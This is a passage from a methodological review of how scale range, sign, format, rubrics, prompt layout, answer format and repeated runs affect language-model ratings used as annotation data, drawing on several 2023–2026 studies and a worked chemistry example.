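The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM 5.3 Flash. Each used every scale twice, once with a short prompt and once with a rubric added, producing nearly 1.9 million scores in total.

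To compare a score of 2 on one scale with a score of 7 on another, Jo and colleagues first normalised them. If $r$ is the raw score and the scale runs from $a$ to $b$, the normalised score is

$$z = \frac{r - a}{b - a},$$

which is 0 at the bottom of every scale and 1 at the top. They then compared only pairs of scales that differ in one feature. There are 40 such pairs: 8 differ in format, 24 in range and 8 in sign.

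For each pair, they computed the average distance between a text's two normalised scores. They also split the range from 0 to 1 into equal thirds (low, middle and high) and calculated the share of texts that fell into a different third on the second scale. For toxicity, the thirds stand for not toxic, moderately toxic and extremely toxic.

Suppose a model rates one rude comment for toxicity and gives these invented answers:

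| Scale | What differs from the first row | Score | Normalised | Third | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10, whole numbers | – | 3 | 0.30 | low | – |
| 0 to 10, decimals allowed | format | 3.5 | 0.35 | middle | 0.05 |
| 0 to 20, whole numbers | range | 4 | 0.20 | low | 0.10 |
| −5 to +5, whole numbers | sign | 2 | 0.70 | high | 0.40 |

Changing the format barely moves the score, but the comment changes category because the score crosses a boundary. The score moves twice as far when the range changes, yet the category stays the same. With the signed scale, the comment goes from not toxic to extremely toxic, although a raw score of 2 looks milder than a 3.

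### A tenth of the scale

Changing one feature moved the normalised score by about 0.10 on average and put roughly 20 percent of the texts in a different third. The three features had similar effects:

| Feature changed | Average shift | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Range | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Sign | 0.085 | 20.3% |

Some of this movement would occur even if the models' judgements stayed the same. A three-point scale with whole numbers has only the normalised values 0, 0.5 and 1. If a model's underlying judgement of a text is 0.30, the nearest available rating is 0.5, which moves the text from the low third to the middle third. If the underlying judgements were spread evenly from 0 to 1, this rounding alone would produce an average shift of 0.125 and change the category of 17 percent of the texts. On a 21-point scale, rounding would produce an average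 shift of only 0.0125 and change the category of 2 percent.

Switching format had an effect of 0.146 on three-point scales and 0.078 on 21-point scales, and between 18 and 20 percent of texts changed category at every scale length. Rounding could therefore account for most of the effect on the shortest scales but very little on the longest. These estimates are rough because real scores are not spread evenly, but the 21-point result is hard to explain without some change in how the models assign numbers.

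The names of the levels also add to the shift. On the three-point scale for political leaning, "left" is the lowest level, but on the five-point scale it is second, above "far left". A model that answers "left" both times is consistent, but its normalised score moves from 0 to 0.25. This may partly explain why changing the range had nearly twice the effect on whole-number scales (0.128) as on continuous ones (0.068).

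The models ran with their usual random sampling, and Jo and colleagues don't report scoring the texts twice on the same scale, so an unknown part of the 20 percent is run-to-run variation. More reasoning made little difference. Raising the three openly available models from their lowest reasoning level to their highest reduced the average shift by 0.006 to 0.016, and one of them became less stable when the range changed.

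### Toxicity below zero

On average, 20 percent of items changed category, but the share differed widely between tasks. It was 8 to 10 percent for film reviews and 13 to 15 percent for political sentences, depending on which feature of the scale was changed. For the toxicity of comments, it varied from 29 percent for a change of range to 40 percent for a change of sign.

Jo and colleagues suggest that negative numbers don't suit a quantity that runs in one direction. Sentiment and political leaning each have two opposite poles with a neutral point between them, whereas toxicity starts at none and goes up. On a scale from −5 to +5, "none" should be −5, but 0 is the more natural choice. The models seem to have used 0 that way, even though the prompt told them to give non-toxic text the lowest score. On continuous signed scales, 47 to 52 percent of the comments ended up in the high third, against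 12 to 22 percent on continuous unsigned scales. Random variation between runs would not shift so many comments in the same direction.

People make a similar adjustment. Jo and colleagues cite a 1991 survey experiment by Schwarz and colleagues, in which respondents used a scale with the same verbal endpoints, numbered either 0 to 10 or −5 to +5. They chose the lower half less often when its numbers were negative, apparently because they took a negative number to mean the opposite of the quality rather than its absence.

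The explanation is probably right but incomplete. If a model always put "none" at 0 and used only the upper half of the signed scale, a comment at $u$ on the unsigned scale would move to $(1+u)/2$. Every comment in the low third would move to the middle third, and every comment in the middle third would move to the high third. On continuous scales, 78 to 88 percent of comments would change category. The actual average, which includes whole-number scales, was 40 percent. This suggests that the models did this for only some comments, or switched between the two readings. Such switching could also explain part of the instability when only the format or the range changed, because half of those comparisons are between two signed scales. Changing between signed and unsigned scales had less effect on whole-number scales (16 percent of all texts changed category, against 24 percent on continuous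 ones), perhaps because the whole-number prompts also name the levels between the middle and the ends.

Toxicity was the only one-directional quality in the experiment, so something else about the comments could be responsible, but two other studies fit the explanation. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score answers to difficult open-ended questions on 13 numerical ranges. The average score was almost the same on the −5 to +5 range as on 0 to 5 (97.6 against 97.4 out of 100 after normalisation). Answer quality runs from bad to good, so a negative score has an obvious meaning. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that toxicity was among the most stable of six rating tasks when the scale changed between 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, none of which goes below zero. That study used different texts, so the comparison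 is only rough.

### Where the sensitivity comes from

The 1,200 combinations of task, model, prompt and pair of scales each have an average shift and a share of changed categories. For both measures, Jo and colleagues calculated how much of the variation across combinations each factor explains.

| Factor | Variation in score shift | Variation in category changes |
|---|---|---|
| Which two scales are compared | 40.3% | 8.9% |
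| Task | 29.7% | 58.9% |
| Particular scales on particular tasks | 15.8% | 16.0% |
| Model | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Rubric or no rubric | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| All other combinations | 11.6% | 14.9% |

It makes sense that the task affects category changes more than score shifts. A moderate shift changes a text's category only if its score is near a boundary, and how many scores are depends on the texts. Most film reviews are clearly positive or clearly negative, so they stay in the same third.

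These percentages describe variation in how sensitive the scores are to the scale, not variation in the scores themselves. The rubric's tiny share means that scores moved about as much between scales with a rubric as without one. The rubric could still have changed the scores, and for political leaning it evidently did, since agreement with the reference labels was lower with the rubric for every model on every scale.

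The small share for the model suggests that picking a better one may not solve the problem. All five models were sensitive to all three features, but they were all fairly light models at low reasoning settings, so the comparison leaves out the strongest models available.

### What carries over to solubility

All three qualities are social constructs that no instrument measures, but at least two of the effects would also occur if a chemist asked a model to rate the solubility of molecules. Rounding would occur because it depends only on how many values the scale allows. The problem with level names would occur whenever a longer scale adds "very low" below "low".

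The advice about negative numbers should apply too, since solubility runs in one direction, starting at none. A signed scale could also mislead because chemists usually express solubility as the logarithm of a concentration, which is negative for most drug-like molecules. On a scale from −5 to +5, a model might answer −4 because it recalls a logarithm of about −4 or because it judges the molecule to be near the bottom of the scale, and a reader couldn't tell which from the number. A scale from 0 (practically insoluble) to 4 (very soluble) avoids both problems.

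The size of the effects probably doesn't carry over to solubility. In the study by Kim and colleagues, scores were steadier for tasks with a definite right answer, such as mathematics, than for tasks that call for judgement. Relative to the 0–5 scale, 11.8 percent of scores moved by more than a tenth of the range on the first kind of task and 19.9 percent on the second. Solubility has a right answer, but a model that sees only a structure has to estimate it, so solubility scores may fall anywhere between the two kinds of task in steadiness.

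A chemist also has options that a sociologist lacks. One is to define the groups by physical boundaries, as the photoswitch prompt does, so that every number on the scale has a meaning outside the prompt. Another is to check which scale orders the molecules more accurately, using measured solubilities for a few dozen of them. If the labels are used only to rank the molecules, this check matters more than either of the two measures above, because a uniform shift in the labels doesn't change the ranking.

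### The search for a best scale

Jo and colleagues compared the scores with existing labels, and how well three-point scales matched them depended on the task. For political leaning, where the labels have three categories (left, centre and right), the three-point scale was the best match among whole-number scales. For sentiment, where the labels are average ratings from many people, three-point whole-number scales have too few values to rank 5,000 reviews, and they gave the lowest rank correlations, at 0.87 to 0.90.

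Li and colleagues looked for the best scale more directly. Twelve graduate students and six language models, including GPT-4o, rated the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed. The items came from six collections, with tasks such as rating the similarity of two sentences or the quality of a summary. The researchers used the intraclass correlation to measure agreement between the average human score and the average model score. This measure equals 1 only if the two sets of scores are identical. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one set is consistently higher.

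| Scale | People with models | Among people | Among models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.941 | 0.950 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.953 | 0.947 |

They recommend the 0–5 scale on this evidence, but its lead over 0–100 is tiny. With 150 items, a coefficient of this size has a standard error of roughly 0.02. The 0–100 scale did better than 0–5 for sentence similarity and for the weakest model, and 0–10 did best for chatbot answers.

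The weak result for 0–10 may have more to do with the people than with the models. The models agreed with one another slightly better on 0–10 than on the other scales, but the people agreed least on it. Most of that drop came from the six men, whose agreement among themselves fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10, while agreement among the six women hardly changed. People rated on each scale in a separate session, so a few careless ratings in one session could have contributed to the drop. This study therefore isn't a reason to expect 0–10 to do worse when a model's scores are compared with existing human labels, which stay the same whatever scale the model uses.

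Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge*, found no single best scale size in a radiology study. They had six openly available models rate 180 summaries of patient records on scales of 4, 5, 7 and 10 points, and compared the ratings with those of radiologists. Overall agreement was highest with 5 points for some models and with 10 for others, and the best size also varied between criteria such as completeness and redundancy. The radiologists had used a 5-point scale, which converts easily to 10 points, so those two sizes might have had an advantage over 4 and 7.

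Agreement was also weaker than it looks. Borisov and colleagues report Kendall's coefficient of concordance $W$, which for two raters without ties is related to the rank correlation by

$$W = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}.$$

Unrelated ratings therefore score 0.5. Each value appears to compare one model with the radiologists' joint rating. If so, the best overall result of 0.66 corresponds to a rho of only 0.32, and the same model's result on its worst scale corresponds to a rho of 0.24. With 180 summaries, a difference that small could easily arise by chance.

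Such averages can hide large differences in the scores for a single summary. The same model rated one summary's completeness 3 out of 4, 4 out of 5, 6 out of 7 and 4 out of 10. On scales that start at 1, the normalised scores are 0.67, 0.75, 0.83 and 0.33. The model listed the same faults every time, so its assessment of the text was stable even though its rating changed.

Bad scales are easier to identify than the best one. Kim and colleagues found that unusual and narrow ranges caused the most trouble. On a scale from 0.74 to 1.48, 24 percent of the scores differed from those on a 0–5 scale by more than a tenth of the range. The share was 16 percent on a scale from 6.0 to 7.0, but 81.5 percent on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2. A likely reason is that the model often stops at a round number such as 7, which is the top of the 6.0–7.0 scale but only 80 percent of the way up the 6.2–7.2 scale. Few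 researchers would choose such a range deliberately, but they might create one by copying the minimum and maximum of a measured property into the prompt.

### Do rubrics steady the scores?

Jo and colleagues included rubrics to find out why the scale affects scores. A detailed rubric should reduce the effect if it arises because the prompt left the criterion vague, but not if the difficulty lies in turning a judgement into a number. Their toxicity rubric had the model score five aspects (hate and harassment, attacks on identity, insults, profanity and threats) and then give one overall score. For every feature of the scale, the average sensitivity with rubrics was within 0.007 of the average without them.

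Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, seem to have found the opposite, since they report that detailed instructions make a model's ratings more consistent across changes to the prompt. They borrowed their method from educational testing, where item response theory estimates a student's ability from answers to questions of differing difficulty. Here the text being rated takes the place of the student, and each version of the prompt takes the place of a question. A text $j$ has a hidden quality $\theta_j$, and the probability that it gets a rating of at least $k$ under prompt version $p$ is

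$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}.$$

The threshold $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which a text has a 50% chance of being rated $k or higher$. The value $\alpha_p$ describes how sharply the prompt separates good texts from bad ones. Each text has the same hidden quality under all versions of a prompt, but each version has its own thresholds and sharpness.

Choi and colleagues derive two measures from this model, prompt consistency and marginal reliability. Texts with the same rating should have similar hidden qualities if the rating is informative. For each prompt version, they compute how widely the qualities spread within each rating and combine the results into one number. Prompt consistency is the standard deviation of these numbers divided by their average. A value of 0 means all versions group the texts equally tightly, and they accept values up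 to 0.10. Marginal reliability is the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects differences between texts rather than uncertainty in the estimates. They accept values of 0.7 or more.

They tested the effect of detailed instructions on ratings of chatbot replies. The short prompt defines naturalness in one sentence, as whether a reply is "like something a person would naturally say". The long prompt adds what to consider (fluency, phrasing and tone) and what should lower or raise the rating. For GPT-4o, the prompt consistency value for naturalness improved from 0.28 to 0.10 (lower is better). Most other combinations of model and criterion also improved, but for Llama 4 Scout the naturalness value rose from 0.33 to 0.44. Each value is based on only four versions of a prompt, so some fluctuation is expected.

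The findings don't conflict, because the two studies changed different things. Choi and colleagues introduced typing errors, extra line breaks and a few synonyms while keeping the scale fixed, whereas Jo and colleagues changed the scale but kept the wording of the task. A longer definition of naturalness can make a misspelled word matter less, but it doesn't specify whether a slightly stiff reply should get a 2 out of 3 or a 3 out of 5.

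They also measured different things. Suppose four replies are rated 1, 1, 2 and 2 under one prompt version and 2, 2, 3 and 3 under another. The same replies are still grouped together, so the spread within each rating is unchanged and prompt consistency is a perfect 0. But on a scale from 1 to 3, every normalised score has moved by 0.5 and every reply has changed category. Prompt consistency can therefore miss the kind of shift that Jo and colleagues found for toxicity.

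Choi and colleagues varied the scale in a separate test and looked mainly at marginal reliability. For naturalness, it ranged across models from 0.57 to 0.87 on a 3-point scale and from 0.91 to 0.95 on a 5-point scale, while a 7-point scale brought no consistent further gain. The increase from 3 to 5 points is unsurprising because a finer scale records more about each text. It doesn't show that the ratings are more correct, because an error that a model repeats under every version of the prompt counts as part of the text's hidden quality.

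The short and long prompts printed in the study also give two different scales for naturalness, 1 to 5 in the instructions and 1 to 3 in the answer format. A third prompt, which adds a request for reasoning, has 1 to 5 in both places. It often produced steadier ratings than the long prompt alone, but the improvement may be partly due to the consistent scale.

The most detailed prompt tested by Borisov and colleagues described every point on the rating scale in a phrase, such as "main elements present but with omissions" for 4 out of 7. This prompt never produced the highest overall agreement with the radiologists. Describing only the two ends of the scale was best or tied for best with all six models. The full descriptions also tended to lower the scores, perhaps because a summary that lacked one listed element dropped a level even if it was otherwise good. The models were medium-sized, and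 the researchers didn't test whether full descriptions reduce the differences between scales, which they might do even without improving agreement with experts.

Clearer rubrics can also make different models agree more with one another. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, apply rubrics to summaries, medical conversations and chat replies. They identified the clauses on which the models disagreed most and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them. For the summaries, this raised Krippendorff's alpha among the five models by 0.069 but did not improve their agreement with the human experts. Rewriting other clauses instead barely changed alpha. For the medical conversations and chat replies, neither agreement among the models nor agreement with the experts clearly changed.

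A rubric can make judgements more accurate. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests how well models judge other models' use of software tools. Replacing a structured rubric with a single sentence lowered one judge's agreement with the correct verdicts by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points. The effect was different with another pair of models, and on hard tasks, whether the rubric raised or lowered agreement depended on the pair.

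## Changing only the layout or the required answer format

Researchers can change a prompt's layout or its required answer format while keeping the wording, rubric and scale the same. A layout change might replace colons with dashes or move the worked examples to the end. A format change might require a bare label, a label with a reason, or labels for fifty items in one reply. Layout carries no meaning, so it shouldn't affect the labels. The answer format can legitimately affect them, because it determines what the model writes before each label.

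### Colons, capitals and spaces

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, built a tool called FormatSpread to measure the effect of layout. It works on prompts made of named fields, such as "Passage:" followed by a text and "Answer:" followed by a label. A set of rules generates layouts that use the same words but differ in capitals, in the separator after each field name, in the spacing between fields, or in how they number the options. If $a_i$ is the model's accuracy with layout $i$, the spread is

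$$\max_i a_i - \min_i a_i.$$

Testing 320 layouts on 1,000 items each would take 320,000 requests, so FormatSpread looks only for the best and worst layouts. It keeps an estimate of each layout's accuracy and of how uncertain that estimate is. To find the best layout, it draws one plausible accuracy at random for every layout in each round, tests the layout with the highest draw on a few more items, and updates the estimate. Poor layouts soon stop being tested. Half of the requests go to this search, and the other half to finding the worst layout in the same way. With 51,200 requests, the method came within one percentage point of the true spread, while dividing the requests equally among the layouts came within four.

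Across 53 tasks and several Llama 2 and Falcon models, the median spread in accuracy was 7.5 points with only 10 random layouts per task, and the largest was 76 points. On one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4 to 83 percent. A layout that suited one model often didn't suit another, so there was no single layout to recommend. The spread also tends to grow with the number of layouts tried, so a spread from 10 layouts can't be compared with one from 320.

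Those models are long out of date, and later tests of punctuation have mostly used small or medium-sized models. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) varied the character that separates worked examples in prompts to Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. Adding a line to the prompt that named the separator improved average performance by 1.5 to 27.9 percent. The line is easy to add, so it seems worth including in any prompt with examples.

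### Moving the examples

More recent models are still sensitive to the order of a prompt's parts. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, had ten large models sort 200 sentences from film reviews into five groups, from very negative to very positive. The prompt included 25 labelled examples. The researchers reordered the examples, moved all or half of them after the sentence to be labelled, and reversed the numbering so that 1 meant very positive. The table shows the percentage of sentences that changed group for four of the models.

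| Model | Examples reordered | Examples moved | Numbers reversed | Same prompt repeated, with sampling | Numbers reversed, with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.0 | 32.5 | 8.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.0 | 61.5 | 10.5 | 0.0 | 10.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0 | 13.5 | 14.0 | 4.5 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30.5 | 34.0 | 18.0 | 16.0 | 21.0 |

The first three columns come from runs without random sampling. The first two count a sentence as changed if its group changed under any of several arrangements, so each sentence has more chances to be counted than in the third. The last two columns separate the effect of the numbering from run-to-run variation. For six of the ten models, reversing the numbers changed significantly more labels than repeating the prompt did. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, much of the apparent effect could be run-to-run variation.

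Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 26 points of accuracy when all the examples came after the sentence it had to label. Perhaps it sometimes labelled the last example instead. Many rubric prompts contain no examples, so the largest effects in the table don't apply to them, but the effect of the numbering might.

Wang and colleagues tested punctuation only on Qwen3-8B, a small model. Replacing the colon after field names with a space or a tab lowered its accuracy by 4 to 6 points. This drop is much smaller than the extreme cases of 2023, but still large for a change that most people would never report. Whether the largest current models react to a missing colon is an open question. Researchers can avoid the issue by generating every prompt from one saved template and publishing that template.

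### Label first or reason first

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the prompt and on the tokens that the model has already written, but not on anything that comes later. Suppose a chemist wants a label and a reason for each molecule in JSON, a text format that programs can read easily. The reply could take either of these forms:

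```json
{"reason": "two cyano groups, no donor groups", "label": 4}
{"label": 4, "reason": "two cyano groups, no donor groups"}
```

In the first form, the model mentions the cyano groups before it gives the label, so they can influence the choice. In the second, it gives the label 4 first, so the reason it writes afterward can't have affected the label, though it may sound just as good.

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that the required answer format can greatly affect accuracy. When asked to join the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 57 percent right if it worked through the names in ordinary text. In JSON mode, a setting that makes the reply valid JSON, it put the answer before the reasoning every time, and accuracy fell to 2 percent.

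*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) sensibly recommends a fixed format with a whole-number score and an optional reason, but its example lists the score first. If the model doesn't reason before answering, putting the reason first would let the score draw on the reason.

Many current models write hidden reasoning before the visible reply. Even a label at the start of the reply can then draw on several hundred words of reasoning, so the order of the two fields matters much less. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found that at most about 3 percent of the sentences in this hidden reasoning mentioned anything to do with format, and that its length depended mainly on the question.

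However, hidden reasoning isn't always available. GPT-5.2, one of the models in the gene test, has it off by default. Most of the models that Wang and colleagues ran with reasoning disabled still produced some hidden tokens, so the setting isn't fully reliable either. Software that enforces a format can also interfere with reasoning. In *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026), a rule that the whole reply must be JSON restricted the text in which two models did their reasoning. The researchers added a version that let these models reason freely and applied the rule only to the final answer.

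### Do strict formats make models worse?

Tam and colleagues concluded that strict formats lower performance, and their paper is often cited for this. Their own results are more mixed. These are the accuracies of Gemini 1.5 Flash, in percent:

| Task | Ordinary text | Prompt asks for JSON | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters of four names | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| School mathematics | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
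| Choosing among 49 diagnoses | 41.6 | 60.3 | 84.9 |
| Sorting financial texts | 63.5 | 65.2 | 66.8 |
| Judging whether sports sentences are plausible | 79.9 | 78.9 | 77.8 |
| Sorting stereotypes | 68.6 | 70.3 | 67.2 |

JSON mode greatly reduced performance on the two tasks that require multi-step reasoning, but it made little difference or helped on the four classification tasks. The large gain on diagnoses probably came from limiting the possible answers, as Tam and colleagues suggest.

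The same year, .txt, a company that develops software for enforcing formats, published a rebuttal. Kurt's *Say What You Mean* pointed out that the prompts for JSON mode were much worse than those for ordinary text. One told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. With a better prompt, Llama 3 8B got 73 percent of the last-letter questions right when the prompt only asked for JSON and 77 percent when software enforced it. The company has an obvious interest in this result, and the difference is six answers out of 150. But the criticism of the prompts is correct, and an independent reply, dylancastillo.co's *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), accepts it for this model while maintaining that strict formats can hurt performance.

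Later studies distinguish asking for a format in the prompt from enforcing it with software, which blocks every token that would break the format and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Lee and colleagues tested six openly available models on mathematics, science and logic. Accuracy was 61.5 percent with free text, 57.3 percent when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7 percent when software also enforced it, so most of the loss came from asking for the format. Having the model answer freely and then convert its answer to the format in a second request recovered most of the lost accuracy. Three of the four commercial models lost almost no accuracy when the prompt only asked for a format.

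Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, even prove that enforcement can't reduce the chance of a correct answer. Let $P$ be the probability that the model writes the correct answer, and let $Z_t$ be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step $t$ along the way. If the format permits the correct answer, its probability under enforcement is

$$P_{\text{enforced}} = \frac{P}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \ge P,$$

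since no $Z_t$ is larger than 1. The proof assumes that the reasoning before the answer stays the same. It therefore covers a rule that applies only to the final label, but not one that shortens or reshapes the reasoning.

That gap may explain some of the contrary results. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, forced small models to return only an answer in a fixed format. All the replies became valid, but accuracy fell from 19.7 to 11.0 percent. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), asking for JSON had a small effect, while enforcing it lowered scores by 1.2 points with Qwen3-8B, 4.4 with gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 with Llama 3.1 8B. The size of the drop evidently depends a lot on the model.

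In *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Cook and Song (2026) provide the closest evidence for sorting and rating. They had openly available models classify texts in five collections, with 3 to 151 possible labels and no written reasoning. Average accuracy over nine models was 0.724 with a plain label and 0.723 with JSON. Enforcing the format changed these averages to 0.723 and 0.715, respectively. Also asking for a confidence rating, before or after the label, made almost no difference.

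Replacing the label names with single letters did lower accuracy, to 0.671 in plain text and 0.686 in JSON. The model then has to match each letter to its label, so names seem safer than codes. The drop may be smaller if the prompt includes examples that use the codes. In the film-review prompts and similar tasks, Qwen3-8B was only 1.3 points less accurate with numbers than with words.

So a researcher who wants labels can ask for JSON without worrying much about average accuracy. Individual labels might still change, as the choices did between the recipe prompts. Cook and Song report accuracies but not how often two formats gave the same label.

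### One skipped molecule

Putting many items into one prompt saves money because the rubric is sent only once, but the labels can then end up beside the wrong items. Suppose a chemist sends eight molecules and asks for eight labels in order. The model skips molecule 3 and carries on:

| Molecule | Label it should have received | Label in the chemist's table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
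| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | – |

The model classified seven molecules correctly, but five of the seven labels in the table are wrong. Counting the labels reveals the error here, but if the model had added an extra label at the end, the count would be right and the table would look normal. Asking for a number with each label, as the redox prompt does, is only a partial safeguard, because a model can write 3 after 2 without referring to the third molecule.

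A better method is to give each molecule an arbitrary code, such as K7 or R2, and to require the code next to the label. The program then matches labels to molecules by code and ignores their position. In R, with the molecules in `items` and the reply in `answer`:

```r
stopifnot(!anyDuplicated(answer$code),           # no molecule twice
          setequal(answer$code, items$code),     # none missing, none invented
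          all(answer$label %in% 0:4))            # only permitted labels
labelled <- merge(items, answer, by = "code")    # match by code
```

If the model now skips molecule 3, the second check fails and the other seven labels stay with the right molecules. The model could still copy the codes in order while judging the wrong structures. A second run in a different order would reveal this, because the two sets of labels would disagree mostly on items that came after the error in one of the runs.

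It's hard to say how often current models lose their place like this, but a related problem is better known. *STaR-DRO* (2026) describes "format drift" as a common failure in long structured replies, where the model gradually departs from the required format from one entry to the next. Enforcing the format prevents drift, but it doesn't ensure that a valid label belongs to the right item. Enforcement can also cause odd failures. In *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), a model under enforcement sometimes wrote blank lines until it reached its length limit, since blank lines are valid JSON, and the team went back to unenforced replies.

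### Changed answers or misread answers?

Some apparent changes in accuracy come from the program that reads the replies. Kurt scored one set of stored answers to the last-letter task in three ways. A strict search for the phrase given in the instructions gave an accuracy of 0.35, a second language model reading the answers gave 0.57, and a more flexible search gave 0.61. The strict search rejected answers such as "AAA R" because of the space. If one prompt produces more such replies than another, the model will look sensitive to the prompt even when its answers are the same.

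Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this explains much of the prompt sensitivity in the literature. They tested seven models on six sets of questions with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions, the answer format and the way of asking for a reply. They scored the answers by conventional rules and also had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. Under the conventional rules, Gemma 2's accuracy on a set of school science questions ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When Gemini judged the answers, the standard deviation was 0.005. For mathematics, where the rules could recognise equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similarly stable results.

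For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the options, whereas the judge evaluated an answer that the model had written out. Some of the improvement may therefore come from letting the model answer normally, not just from reading its replies less rigidly.

People also checked the answers produced with all 12 templates for a sample of 50 questions from each set. For 73 percent of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence that templates have minimal impact. The other 27 percent were answered correctly with some templates and incorrectly with others, and on graduate-level science questions the share was 48 percent. These figures don't count changes from one wrong answer to another.

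The argument is convincing for a benchmark that needs only an average score, but it applies much less when the labels are the data. If a program fails to read "two" as 2, it records a false change, and more flexible parsing fixes this. When one reply contains a readable 2 and the other a readable 3, however, the data differ, and no judge can treat the two labels as synonyms.

If a share $u_1$ of the replies to one prompt and $u_2$ of the replies to another contain no readable label, these replies can account for disagreement on at most $u_1 + u_2$ of the items. For example, if 1 and 2 percent of the replies are unreadable and the results differ for 15 percent of the items, the two prompts must produce different readable labels for at least 12 percent of the items.

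## Scoring journal articles many times over

Many of the comparisons above don't include a repeat run of the same prompt, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement between two prompts would also have appeared between two runs of one prompt. Mike Thelwall, an information scientist at the University of Sheffield, and his co-authors have sent the same prompt five, ten or thirty times for the same journal articles. Their studies show how much the scores vary between runs and what researchers gain by averaging them.

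### Star ratings that no longer exist

The articles come from the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's national assessment of university research. Thelwall and Mohammadi (2025) report in *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* that 1,120 experts rated the work submitted in the 2021 round. They used a scale of 1* (nationally recognised), 2* (internationally recognised), 3* (internationally excellent) and 4* (world-leading). The experts judged originality (how new the aims, methods or findings are), significance (the work's value to scholars or society) and rigour (how far readers can rely on the findings). The language models get almost the same instructions as the experts, followed by an article's title and abstract.

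The REF deleted the scores of individual articles and published only the percentage of each department's work at each level. Thelwall and his co-authors therefore give every article its department's average score. If 90 percent of a department's work got 4* and the rest got 3*, each of its articles counts as 3.9.

This substitute lowers the correlations. Let $r$ be the correlation between a model's scores and the experts' deleted scores, and $b$ the share of the variation in the experts' scores that lies between departments. If the model's scores depend on the department only through the quality of the article, their correlation with the departmental averages is

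$$r_{\text{dept}} = r\sqrt{b}.$$

With $b = 0.1$, a model that agreed with the experts on every article would reach a correlation of only 0.32, and a model with a true correlation of 0.6 would reach 0.19. So the low values in these studies don't necessarily mean the models rank articles badly. Thelwall (2025), in *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?*, reports average correlations of 0.285 for GPT-4o, 0.252 for GPT-4o mini and 0.239 for Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that anyone can download.

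The substitute can also make a model look too good. If highly rated departments tend to write smoother abstracts and the model gives smooth writing higher scores, the correlation will rise even if the model judges quality no better. Leaving out the middle departments also makes a high correlation easier to reach. *In Which Fields Can ChatGPT Detect Journal Article Quality?* (2024) reported correlations from −0.12 in clinical medicine to 0.78 in psychology, but its articles came only from the top and bottom departments.

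Official scores still exist for one kind of REF document, the statements in which departments describe their facilities, staff and strategy. Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd (2025), in *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?*, had GPT-4o mini rate 1,872 of these statements. Its ratings correlated with the official scores at above 0.6 in 27 of 34 fields. The proxy presumably explains part of the difference from 0.252, but the statements are also easier to rank because they contain facts such as research income.

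Thelwall also scored 2,780 health and life science articles himself, which gives a second set of reference values. These values are for individual articles, but they reflect only his judgement, and he is not an expert in any of the six fields.

### Five answers to one prompt

Gemma gave the same score all five times for 95.7 percent of 104,187 articles. For Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, the share was only 45 percent. Averaging the five scores raised Gemma's correlation with the departmental averages by 0.1 to 2 percent, depending on the broad subject area, and Gemini's by 8 percent. These gains are relative, so an 8 percent gain would raise a correlation of 0.25 to 0.27.

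Later, Thelwall and Mohammadi compared single scores with averages of five scores in 16 contexts, which combined different models with the two sets of reference values. The average did better in all 16. The contexts all use the same 2,780 articles, so they aren't independent confirmations, but the result makes it unlikely that averaging helps only with a particular model.

Averaging helps even when most of the scores are wrong. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) explains this with four invented articles:

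| Article | Expert score | Five scores from the model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
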